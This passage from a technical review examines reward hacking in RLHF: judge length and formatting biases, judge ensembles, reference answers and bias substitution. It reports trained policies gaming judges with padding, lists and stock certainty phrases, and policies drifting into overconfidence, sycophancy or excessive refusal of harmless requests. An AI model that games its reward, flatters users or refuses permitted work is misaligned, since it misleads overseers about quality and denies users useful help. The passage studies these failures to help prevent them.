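| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5% | 25.1% | 15.6% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7% | 39.6% | 28.9% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.8% | 53.9% | 40.0% | 42.4% |

RubricArmor had the highest length-controlled win rate for all three policies. Yang and colleagues conclude that the policies improved by doing the task properly rather than by writing longer or more heavily formatted answers. The table supports this for the smallest model. For the other two, less than half of the raw gain remained after the correction for length, so longer answers probably account for much of it. The problem is worse with ChasingTail's rubrics on Qwen2.5-7B, where the win rate falls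 from 40.0% to 31.9% after the correction.

The loop can repair only defects that its quality judge rates as serious. If the judge rates padding as harmless, the final rubric will still allow it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors can carry over into the rubric.

### Comparing an answer with a known good one

A reference answer shows the judge how much content is enough, which a list of criteria that check whether content is present doesn't. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, wrote a prompt that tells the judge to check facts against the reference, prefer brief answers unless the user asks for an explanation, and discourage content that goes beyond the reference. They tested it with 11 open models as judges, mostly using references written by GPT-4o.

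When given the reference, the judges agreed with people on 79.1% of pairs across five human-labelled sets, compared with 73.7% without it. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where the worse answer has more superficial appeal, accuracy rose from 67.8% to 74.9%. The prompt without a reference also told the judge to consider verbosity, so that instruction alone can't explain the gain. An older prompt that supplied GPT-4o's reference with little guidance on how to use it reached only 74.0% overall. A prompt that only asked the judge to pick the answer closest to the reference, including in style, reached 77.7% and was less accurate than the full prompt on all five sets.

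Shi and colleagues also used the method in training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B first learned to imitate DeepSeek-V3's answers. Each model then judged its own new answers against those references and trained on the resulting preferences with DPO. Average win rates were 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval and 3.6 points higher on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, than when the models judged their answers without references. These win rates don't show whether the answers became shorter or less formatted. Both models had also copied DeepSeek-V3's style before they began judging.

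A reference answer could limit amplification the way the target length does in Singhal and colleagues' content-free reward, because an answer much longer than the reference would lose credit. But the policy would then drift towards the reference's length and layout. If a verbose model wrote the references, the judge would reward verbosity up to the length of those references.

In *Curse of Knowledge* (2025), judges favoured answers that shared a reference's structure and key words over better ones, and marked down valid solutions that differed from it. This matters most for questions with no single right answer. A reply to "How can I sleep better?" that suggests less caffeine may be as good as a reference that suggests a fixed bedtime, but a judge that penalises departures from the reference would score it lower. Judges given rubrics also tended to overlook qualities that the criteria didn't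 list.

Judges can also trust a reference too much or too little. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested judges on tool calls, the commands that a model sends to other software, and replaced one correct value in the reference with a wrong one. On two benchmarks, judges then accepted correct values 15 to 57 points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often. But in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), judges grading factual answers tended to ignore a reference that contradicted what they had learned in training. The results may differ because judges already know many facts but can't know the right value for a particular tool call. They also have little independent knowledge of how long an essay should be, so the length of a reference essay could strongly influence their verdicts.

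## Do several different judges cancel each other's biases?

Rubrics and reference answers change what one judge looks at. Developers can instead score each answer with several judges and combine the scores, hoping that the judges make different mistakes. A group of reward models is usually called an ensemble, and a group of LLM judges is usually called a panel.

### What averaging removes

Suppose judge j gives an answer the score

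r_j = q + b_j·c + e_j

Suppose judge j gives an answer the score q + b_j c + e_j, where q is the answer's quality, c is 1 if the answer contains a surface cue and 0 otherwise, b_j is the bonus the judge gives the cue, and e_j is random error. If the errors are independent, averaging k judges divides the typical size of the errors by √k, but it doesn't shrink the bonuses in this way. For an answer with the cue, the average score approaches q plus the average bonus, so the bias cancels only if some judges penalize the cue about as much as the others reward it.

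Averaging judges can make a bias they share determine the ranking more often. Suppose every judge adds 0.2 to the longer of two equally good answers, and each score also has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single judge then ranks the longer answer first 76% of the time. The average of five such judges does so 94% of the time, because averaging reduces the random error but leaves the 0.2 bonus unchanged.

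The random errors may not be independent either. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then k judges provide as much evidence as

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine LLM judges, which makes the panel worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

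### Ways of combining the scores

The simplest rule is to take the mean. More cautious rules use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the mean:

R = mean(r_j) − λ · variance(r_j)

The table applies these rules to Soumik's five judges. The calculation assumes that each judge's bias score, measured on pairs of answers with the same content, acts as a fixed bonus and that the judges otherwise agree.

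| Rule | Bonus for padding | Bonus for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | +0.18 | +0.53 |
| Median | +0.24 | +0.68 |
| Mean minus half the variance | +0.16 | +0.50 |
| Mean minus the standard deviation | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Lowest score | −0.12 | +0.10 |

GPT-4o gave markdown the smallest bonus, 0.10, so any weighted average of the five judges gives it a bonus of at least 0.10. Taking the lowest score does too, because a cue that raises every judge's score raises the lowest score by at least the smallest bonus. A large enough disagreement penalty could cancel the markdown bonus here, but only because the judges' bonuses differ. If all five gave markdown a bonus of 0.5, the variance would be zero and the penalty would not reduce the bonus.

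Taking the lowest or median score also requires the scores to be on a common scale. Bradley–Terry training does not determine the overall level of the scores, so one reward model may score every answer to a prompt 10 points higher than another. The lowest score would then always come from the second model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

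Panels of LLM judges often decide by majority vote, which can exaggerate a preference the judges share. If Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash voted independently and never called a tie, the majority would choose markdown 86% of the time. That is a style bias of 0.73, compared with an average of 0.50 for the three judges.

Developers can also average the judges' weights instead of their scores, a method Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024 as WARM. They train several reward models from the same starting model and average each parameter, which produces one model that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. This is identical to taking the mean score if the models differ only in the final layer that computes the score, and approximates it otherwise. If every model rewards a cue, the averaged model still gives that cue roughly the average bonus. The models must also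 have the same architecture and closely related weights, so the method can't combine judges from different model families.

### A panel that cancels one bias and keeps another

Averaging judges looks more promising for length bias than for markdown bias, because some of Soumik's judges preferred shorter answers. The length biases of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash average only about 0.03. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy would favour the padded answer by only 1.7 to 1. The table shows results for the same panel with a different prompt, cue or topic.

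| Cue and condition | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding, plain prompt | −0.12 | −0.04 | +0.24 | +0.03 |
| Padding, step-by-step prompt | +0.06 | +0.26 | +0.32 | +0.21 |
| Padding, combined strategy | +0.14 | +0.28 | +0.36 | +0.26 |
| Markdown, all topics | +0.68 | +0.10 | +0.72 | +0.50 |
| Markdown, maths | +1.00 | +0.35 | +0.95 | +0.77 |
| Markdown, creative writing | 0.00 | −0.45 | +0.40 | −0.02 |

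Under the step-by-step prompt, the panel's average rises to 0.21 and the odds to about 70 to 1. Each judge's score also comes from only 50 pairs, so the average is uncertain by up to roughly 0.15 in either direction, and the cancellation under the plain prompt could be luck. A developer who wanted to rely on the cancellation would have to measure it again after every change to a judge or its prompt.

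The judges' markdown biases cancel in creative writing because GPT-4o prefers plain prose there, but all three judges strongly favour markdown in maths. Since policy optimization compares answers to the same prompt, a panel with no average bias across topics could still push the policy towards markdown in one topic and away from it in another.

### Judges that differ only in their random seeds

Researchers first tested ensembles by varying the random seed, which changes a model's starting parameters and the order or selection of its training data. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, with different seeds. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. This let them compare ensembles of five reward models that shared one pretrained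 model with ensembles of five whose members came from different pretrained models.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out preference pairs. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They disagreed much more about answers chosen by optimization. When two of these models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 40% if they didn't.

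The table compares ensembles that use the mean score with the average result for a single reward model. The policies were trained with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.01), and the win rates are against the starting policy. A larger reward model, trained on the same preference data, did the grading.

| Test | Single judge | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 summaries, win rate | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
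| Best of 32 dialogue answers, win rate | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Policy for summaries, 3-billion judges, grade | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |
| Policy for summaries, 770-million judges, grade | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| Policy for summaries, 220-million judges, grade | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| Policy for dialogue, 3-billion judges, grade | 2.25 | 2.56 | 2.65 |

Both ensembles beat a single judge in every row. The ensemble with different pretraining seeds did better, although the two were nearly tied with the largest judges on summaries. With the smallest judges, strengthening the KL penalty worked better than either ensemble. Tripling β raised the single judge's result from −1.78 to −0.46.

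These grades may overstate the policies' quality because the grader was trained on the same preference data as the judges. When Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data, as a second grader, win rates fell more often as the policy moved away from its starting point.

The ensembles failed to prevent some habits. Training against the ensemble with different pretraining seeds doubled the length of both the Reddit summaries and the passages copied from the post, although the preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In dialogue, the share of answers containing a list rose to about 50%. In the data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained one, so an audit of how often answers with lists were preferred would have found nothing unusual.

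The list result also shows that a bias can survive averaging when only some of the judges strongly share it. Three of the five policies trained against individual members of the ensemble reached about 50% lists, and so did the policy trained against the mean of all five.

On another task, which rewarded summaries for being consistent with their source, the policy trained with each judge learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, and the ensembles gave only small improvements. A short, vague summary has fewer claims to get wrong, so judges can easily share a preference for one.

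Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement between reward models is informative for answers similar to their training data but not for answers far from it. Reward models may extrapolate in the same direction, for example by scoring summaries higher the longer they get. A penalty for disagreement wouldn't detect this.

### Why an earlier experiment looked better

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as true quality. They used this model to label pairs of answers, then reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Finally, they trained five much smaller reward models on identical data with different fine-tuning seeds.

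In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 answers, all the combination rules improved the final gold score, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy labels. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell as N grew when the rule was to take the mean score, but not when it was to take the lowest score or the mean minus a variance penalty.

In PPO training, the cautious rules reduced this decline, and Coste and colleagues eliminated it by adding a KL penalty of β = 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent the decline, and the policy then improved much less. The variance penalty also limited disagreement among the judges, which grew by about 20% during training with noisy labels, compared with about 150% when the mean alone was the reward.

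The two experiments differ mainly in which errors they can detect. In Coste and colleagues' set-up, the gold model defines quality, so if it scores long answers higher, a policy that writes longer answers counts as an improvement. Reversing labels at random adds errors that favour no particular cue, and judges with different seeds can partly average these out. Eisenstein and colleagues used preferences from people, whose choices may systematically favour a cue. They also counted lists and characters in the trained policies' answers, so their study gives more evidence about length and style. Coste and colleagues' result is better evidence that ensembles reduce mistakes that differ between judges.

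Later work has mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three scoring heads and obtained gold scores similar to those from three separate models. This suggests that separately fine-tuned models added little diversity beyond that of three heads on a shared network.

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trains eight copies of some of a reward model's layers to specialize, then merges them into a single set of weights. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model and PPO, the merged model generally achieved higher gold scores than WARM or ensembles of four reward models that used the mean score, the lowest score or a variance penalty. Its gold score still fell after peaking. The evidence about length and style is indirect, because the gold model was trained on the same preference data and may share its biases.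 The judges were also weak, and the three ensembles matched human preferences on only about 55% of one set of dialogue pairs. Fu and Xue warn that ensembles and weight averaging remain vulnerable when their members have similar biases.

### Judges from different model families

Judges from different developers differ in more than their seeds, but they are often trained on overlapping text and similar human preferences. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Two Qwen judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. By the formula above, four judges that differ only in seed would be worth about 1.9 independent judges, and four different models about 2.3. Changing the model family therefore adds less than half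 an independent judge. These figures cover errors in general, so two judges with fairly independent errors could still both favor headings.

Soumik cites two earlier findings. Verga and colleagues found that panels of different LLM judges were more reliable than a single judge, while Ma and colleagues found that adding perspectives can amplify some biases. A panel's reliability on fixed answers doesn't show whether a policy can learn to exploit the whole panel.

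Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested this on GSM8K maths problems. They asked a judge, "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. In their first experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy judged its own answers. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% without any verified answers, nearly matching a policy trained on verified ones. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

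Rentschler and Roberts then added frozen models from three other families (Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral Nemo) and averaged the four rewards. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. They report that the policy found reasoning templates that most of the judges scored highly even though the solutions were wrong.

The averaging rule was already fairly cautious because it averaged the logarithms of the judges' probabilities. Suppose three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01. The ordinary mean is 0.68, but the mean of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of 0.29. One very low probability therefore lowers the reward considerably, so the policy probably had to satisfy nearly all the judges.

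The training objective had no KL penalty, which may have hastened the collapse. One of the four judges was the policy itself, which changed during training, and the others were small or mid-sized base models. With a panel of stronger judges, training might take longer to collapse. The experiment measured accuracy rather than length or formatting, although stock phrases that express certainty resemble the confident tone that other reward models score highly.

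No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a policy against judges from several families and then measured the length or style of its answers. Training runs with one judge at a time provide partial evidence. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), average answer length grew from 1,900 tokens on legal tasks and 2,400 on financial tasks to about 4,900 on both. Answers grew under every judge tested on those tasks, in runs without an effective KL penalty. Some of the extra text may have been useful, but a panel of the same judges would probably not have prevented the growth. In another run, answers shrank from 808 tokens to about one. Adding other judges might have prevented that failure if they didn't share the flaw that caused it.

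A judge from another model family can also reduce the reward for a trick without eliminating it. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a policy trained against a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge learned to write overlong replies, repeat earlier turns and offer several alternative replies in parentheses. These tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training, but it may still have given them some reward.

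### Signals that don't come from a judge's opinion

A program that counts tokens or checks an answer can't share a language model's bias toward fluent or confident text. Rentschler and Roberts showed this by giving the judge the correct answers to some of the training prompts. Accuracy remained stable during the long run when the judge had answers for 10% of prompts, and declined only slightly when it had them for 1%. These few verified answers did more to prevent the collapse than adding three judges did.

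Essays and advice have no correct answer, but a program can still measure their length and format. *How2Everything* (2026) trained policies to write step-by-step instructions, combining an LLM judge's score with a format check and a reward for staying close to the length of a reference answer. The instructions stayed at about the reference length. Without the length reward, they grew to as much as 1.34 to 1.53 times that length, and the apparent gains in quality were large. The improvement that remained with the length reward also held when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not used in training, graded the answers. Their grades are better evidence of quality than the training judge's score, although they may share some of its preferences.

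An independent signal can correct only for what it measures. Rentschler and Roberts added a question about whether a solution was between 200 and 500 characters long and gave the judge the exact count. Solutions became nearly half as long with no significant loss of accuracy, but the count doesn't measure tone. In the dialogue experiment, adding a reward based on length led the policy to other exploits.

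## When one cue is removed, does the policy find another?

The dialogue policy that began using new exploits after its training included a separate length reward is one example of a wider problem. Cues occur together in the answers a policy writes. Short answers tend to contain fewer caveats, for instance, so a correction that shortens answers can also make them sound more certain, even if how the judge scores certainty hasn't changed. Lamparth and colleagues call this effect reward bias substitution.

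Their definition of bias substitution compares the optimal policy under the original judge with the optimal policy under a judge corrected for one cue. Substitution has occurred if the average amount of some other cue differs between the two policies and true quality has not risen. If quality falls and no other cue changes, the result is overcorrection. Zhiheng Li and colleagues reported a similar weakness in image classifiers in 2023, finding that suppressing one shortcut amplifies others.

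### A model with two cues and quality

In the simplest model that Lamparth and colleagues work through, three numbers describe an answer: its length, the amount of a second cue, and its quality. Among the starting policy's answers, each number follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Length has a correlation of ρ with the second cue and σ with quality. The second cue and quality are uncorrelated. The judge's score is

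r = a · length + b · (second cue) + w · quality

and the true reward is w · quality alone. As before, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β). With bell curves, this keeps the spread of every feature the same and moves the averages to

length: (a + ρb + σw)/β

second cue: (ρa + b)/β

quality: (σa + w)/β

The second cue's average depends on both a and b, because a policy that writes longer answers also picks up whatever longer answers tend to contain. Removing length from the score sets a to zero, which changes the second cue's average by −ρa/β and the true reward by −σaw/β, where a is its value before the removal.

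Suppose a = 1, w = 1 and β = 0.5. Longer answers have less of the second cue (ρ = −0.3) and are slightly better (σ = 0.2). The correction raises the second cue by 0.6 and lowers the true reward by 0.4. The table shows the averages behind these changes for b = 0.5, in standard deviations above the starting policy. The two changes are the same for any b.

| Feature | Original judge | Length removed | Length removed, scores stretched |
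|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Second cue | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.37 |
| Quality | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.74 |

The judge rewards the second cue equally before and after the correction. The policy uses the cue more afterward because the reward for length had been limiting its use.

The last column shows that the loss of quality in this example comes from weaker optimization. Removing the length term reduces the standard deviation of the scores from 1.53 to 1.12, and at the same β a narrower spread moves the policy less. Lamparth and colleagues define a version of the correction that stretches the scores back to their original spread. In this example, that version moves the policy exactly as far from its starting point, in KL divergence, as the original judge did. Quality is then higher than under the original judge, but the second cue grows even more. A developer who reports only quality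 could therefore call the same correction a failure or a success, depending on how strongly the corrected judge drives training.

The two correlations also determine the kind of outcome. The next table keeps a = 1, w = 1 and β = 0.5.

| ρ | σ | Change in second cue | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.4 | Success |
| −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 | Contaminated success |
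| −0.3 | 0 | +0.6 | 0 | Neutral bias substitution |
| −0.3 | 0.2 | +0.6 | −0.4 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.4 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

All six rows use the same judge and the same correction. Only the starting policy's answers differ, so a correction that works for one policy may fail for another. Removing only half of the length term moves the second cue and the true reward half as far in the same direction, so in the harmful row even a small correction lowers the true reward at a fixed β.

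The definition can flag a correction too readily. If b = 0, the judge gives no credit for the second cue, and the original policy has 0.6 less of it than the starting policy. Removing the length term returns the cue to its starting level, but the definition counts this as a shift onto another cue because it compares only the two trained policies. It also counts decreases. With ρ = 0.3, the same correction lowers the second cue by 0.6, and if that cue is bold text that the judge over-rewards, the developer has reduced two biases at once. A study therefore needs to report the direction of the change and the starting policy's level.

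Lamparth and colleagues also give the judge a squared length term, γ · length², so that its reward for length can grow faster than linearly. Removing the linear part then changes the second cue and the true reward by 1/(1 − 2γ/β) times as much as before. With γ = 0.1 in the example, the second cue rises by 1.0 and the true reward falls by 0.67. They checked the formulas by fitting a reward model to 100,000 simulated preferences, 50 times for each setting, and the results agreed to within 0.001.

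The simulation confirms the algebra, but real answers don't follow bell curves with fixed correlations. A policy can also learn combinations that its starting point rarely produced, such as a short answer with a clear caveat. The model is most useful for predicting that the cues at risk are those already more common in the starting policy's shorter answers.

### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

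Lamparth and colleagues looked for the effect in a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, using the length-penalty experiment that showed a loss of accuracy on open questions. They trained the model with GRPO for 600 steps against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. They set β to 0.02 and the penalty λ to 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four seeds each. The table shows how the averages changed as the penalty rose.

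| Measure | No penalty | With rising penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the policy states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | no change | no change |
| Sycophancy | no significant change | no significant change |

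Without a length penalty, stated confidence and TriviaQA accuracy both stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues explain that caveats take extra tokens and reward models already score hedged answers lower, so a length penalty gives the policy a second reason to drop caveats. They classify the result as harmful bias substitution because optimization shifted from length to confidence, and accuracy fell.

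The policy became more overconfident with the penalty, mainly because it was wrong more often. If both figures refer to the same questions, stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points with it. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 points of that 19-point increase, and higher stated confidence accounted for the other 4.

The errors may have come from the answers being shorter, in which case the main effect would be overcorrection. An MMLU answer is a single letter, but a small model may do better on an open question if it writes down related facts before answering. Asking the policy trained without a penalty to keep its answers to about 170 tokens would test this. If its accuracy also dropped to about 41%, shortness would explain the errors, and the rise in confidence would be a side effect.

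### Was the penalty too strong?

At λ = 8, the penalty was 0.08 points per token, four times β, so each additional token would make an answer about 55 times less likely under the optimal policy. The trained policy shortened its answers by only 34 tokens, because training stopped long before the optimum and GRPO usually rescales the rewards within each group of answers. Even so, a developer who wanted to remove a mild preference for length would probably choose a smaller penalty.

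There may also have been little length bias to remove. Lamparth and colleagues blame length-balanced training data for some recent reward models' preference for shorter answers, citing the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper among other work. The reward model in the experiment belongs to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. By their definition, a correction must reduce the judge's reliance on the cue. If the judge was already neutral about length, a penalty of 4 or 8 points would have created a bias toward short answers, and the experiment would show the harm of an unnecessary penalty.

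This reading doesn't rule out bias substitution. In the two-cue model, a penalty moves correlated cues in proportion to its size, whether or not the judge had a length bias, so a penalty that is too strong produces the same side effects on a larger scale. If confidence rises in proportion to the penalty, a developer might accept the small side effect of a mild one. Testing several penalties well below 4 would show whether confidence rises steadily with the penalty or only after the policy begins to drop useful content.

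The experiment also covers only one small policy, one reward model, one set of prompts and a short run. A larger model might know the answers to trivia questions without writing much first, and so lose less accuracy. Four seeds can show that the direction of the effect is consistent, but give only a rough idea of how much its size varies between runs. Lamparth and colleagues have released their code, so other groups can repeat the experiment with different models.

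### From length to caution

An earlier experiment found a different problem. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train policies against reward models trained on human preferences for helpful and harmless dialogue answers. During training, they had GPT-4 compare each policy's answers with the starting policy's. Plain PPO improved at first and then got much worse. A length penalty made training more stable, but the win rate still fell late in the run.

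Miao and colleagues attribute this decline to habits that length doesn't capture, such as "excessive caution", and give examples. In a chat model, excessive caution usually means refusing harmless requests or adding warnings to the answer. A length penalty doesn't discourage short refusals, and it may have reinforced the reward model's preference for them, as it would with Singhal and colleagues' harmlessness reward model.

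Lamparth and colleagues cite this result as an early case of bias substitution. The evidence for substitution is weaker than this suggests, because Miao and colleagues also list caution among the habits that policies develop in ordinary RLHF, so the length penalty may have left an existing bias unchanged. In the two-cue example, the second cue ended at 1.0, but 0.4 of that was already present under the original judge. To separate the existing bias from any the penalty added, researchers would have to count overcautious answers in policies trained with and without the penalty.

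A length penalty seems to have made the Llama policy more assertive, whereas the PPO policies became more cautious. Both results are possible because flat assertions and refusals can both be short. Which one a policy learns probably depends on the prompts and on which kind of short answer the reward model scores higher.

### Shorter answers that take the user's side

Agreement with the user is another cue that could grow as answers get shorter. Lamparth and colleagues measured agreement in responses to posts from r/AITA, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used posts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault, and an LLM judge labelled whether each of 14,375 open-ended responses from eight language models endorsed the poster's behaviour.

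After controlling for the model and the prompt, endorsing responses were 124.5 characters, or about 20 words, shorter than the others (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), possibly because telling people they were wrong takes more explanation than agreeing with them. The researchers also asked the models for a separate two-option verdict. That verdict had little connection with length, with endorsement associated with 15.0 fewer characters (interval from 30.3 fewer to 0.3 more). The link therefore seems to lie mostly in how the models word an open-ended reply.

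In the two-cue model, this is a negative ρ between length and endorsement, so a length penalty should increase endorsement. The training experiment found no significant change in sycophancy, but it measured sycophancy by flip rate, which usually counts how often a model abandons an answer after the user objects. A policy could keep its factual answers and still side with users more readily in personal disputes.

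The eight models measured had already been through their developers' training, so the correlation could be different in a starting policy. The labels also came from an LLM judge, which might read a short response as an endorsement because the response contains fewer reservations. Running the r/AITA posts through policies trained with and without a length penalty would test the prediction directly.

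### A penalty on the model's internal state

Developers could also correct for the second cue. In the worked example, removing the judge's credit for it (b = 0) would return the cue to its starting level without lowering quality further. But developers would have to know which cue to look for, and a third might correlate with the first two. Some researchers have therefore tried remedies that don't require naming the cue.

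Miao and colleagues penalize a change inside the policy. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. They define a layer's energy loss as the sum of the absolute values of its input minus the same sum for its output. In the final layer, energy loss rose during PPO training, and it rose most in answers that GPT-4 had flagged as exploiting the reward model. Their method, EPPO, uses the reward

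R′ = r − η · |E − E₀|

where E is the policy's energy loss in the final layer, E₀ is the starting policy's energy loss on the same prompt, and η sets the strength of the penalty.

With Llama3-8B as the starting model, GPT-4 preferred EPPO's answers to those of PPO with a length penalty on 69% of helpfulness prompts and preferred the length-penalised policy's answers on 9%, with the rest tied. On summaries, EPPO won by 46% to 22%. EPPO also beat a policy trained with ODIN, which separates length from quality, by 61% to 11% on the helpfulness prompts. A combination of EPPO and ODIN beat ODIN alone by 67% to 8%.

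These results show that GPT-4 judges answers more favorably with this method, but GPT-4 has its own style preferences, and the win rates don't show which habits disappeared. Miao and colleagues also prove that higher energy loss lowers an upper bound on how closely an answer can depend on its prompt, but only up to a threshold, beyond which the bound rises again. Lowering the bound doesn't guarantee that answers become less relevant, and a flattering answer can depend closely on its prompt, so energy loss may not reveal flattery.

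### Refitting the reward as the policy changes

A judge trained on one set of answers may be wrong about the answers a trained policy writes. Developers can refit the judge during training instead of correcting it once. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) tested this in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* with PARED, which learns a reward from examples of good answers (inverse reinforcement learning) and needs no preference pairs.

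PARED describes each answer with eight numbers: its length, a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from Gemma-3-27B, and the proportions of five topics in its text. A simple classifier, logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their products, learns to distinguish expert answers from the policy's. The reward is

r = log D

where D is the probability the classifier gives to the answer being an expert's. With refitting, the classifier learns again before each policy update, giving half its weight to the original data and half to the policy's recent answers and the matching expert answers.

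A simplified case with length as the only feature shows why refitting the classifier as the policy changes helps. Suppose expert answers average 532 tokens and the policy's average 400, both with a standard deviation of 200. The best classifier then adds (532 − 400)/200² = 0.0033 to the log-odds that an answer is an expert's for each extra token, so the policy learns to write more. Once the policy averages 600 tokens, a refitted classifier subtracts 0.0017 per token, so shorter answers earn more. A frozen classifier keeps rewarding each extra token however long the answers become.

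Wiliński and colleagues found this failure in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate 4,000 expert answers, which GPT-5.1 had written for adults or for children. They then trained it with GRPO and a KL penalty, either freezing the classifier or refitting it. With the classifier frozen, average length rose from 574 tokens in the first 50 steps to 1,480 in the last 50. With refitting, it rose from 553 to 648, so refitting prevented about 90% of the growth.

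At the beginning, the classifier could hardly tell the imitating policy from the experts, scoring the expert answer higher in about 52% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Its length weights therefore reflected a very small difference, but training under the frozen reward made the policy's answers nearly three times as long as the experts' average. By the last measurement, the frozen classifier scored the expert answer higher in fewer than 8% of pairs, despite this large difference in length. The refitted classifier stayed at about 54%.

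The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred each policy to the original Qwen model, leaving out ties. Imitation training alone scored 79.0%.

| Starting policy | Reward includes length | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | yes | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| After imitation training | yes | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Original Qwen model | no | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| After imitation training | no | 83.7% | 84.6% |

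Refitting made a large difference in only one of the four comparisons. In that case, the refitted policy beat the other one 84.2% of the time in a direct comparison (95% interval 81.0% to 87.0%). When training started from the original model, answers did not become much longer under either reward, and the direct comparison was close to even, at 53.4% (48.9% to 57.8%).

When Wiliński and colleagues left length out of the features, the frozen and refitted rewards did about equally well, so most of the quality gain from refitting came from repairing the damage the length feature had caused. They graded the policies with and without length in separate batches, so the two halves of the table aren't strictly comparable. Leaving length out scored at least 11 points higher than refitting with length when training started from the original model, and one or two points lower after imitation training.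 However, developers can leave length out only if they suspect it in advance, while refitting corrected the weight without anyone having to notice the problem.

Refitting slowed the drift but did not stop it. The policy that began from imitation training ended with answers 22% longer than the experts' average. Its distance from the experts across all eight features tripled, from 0.0075 to 0.0236, measured by maximum mean discrepancy, which Wang and colleagues used to compare reward distributions. Each result comes from a single training run. The expert answers came from GPT-5.1, a language model, so the policy moves towards the length and topics of that model's answers, as it would towards the style of any reference answer.

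According to Wiliński and colleagues, Damani and colleagues found in 2026 that a refitted classifier given the full text of stories exploited length and destabilised training, while one given summarised features was more stable. A classifier given the full text can find more cues to correct, but it can also rely on a superficial difference between the experts and the policy.

Refitting a classifier on a small set of features can prevent bias substitution only among those features. When the averages of the features, their squares and their products match the experts', the classifier has nothing left to reward. Correlations between the features then no longer matter, because the next refit would penalize a rise in any of them. In practice, the KL penalty prevents an exact match. PARED's eight features don't include confident tone, so if a policy's answers became shorter and more assertive,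 the classifier would correct the length but could detect the tone only through the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. If Gemma scored confident answers as more helpful than they were, the policy could match the experts' scores by sounding certain instead of by being as useful.

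## How can one tell that a correction worked?

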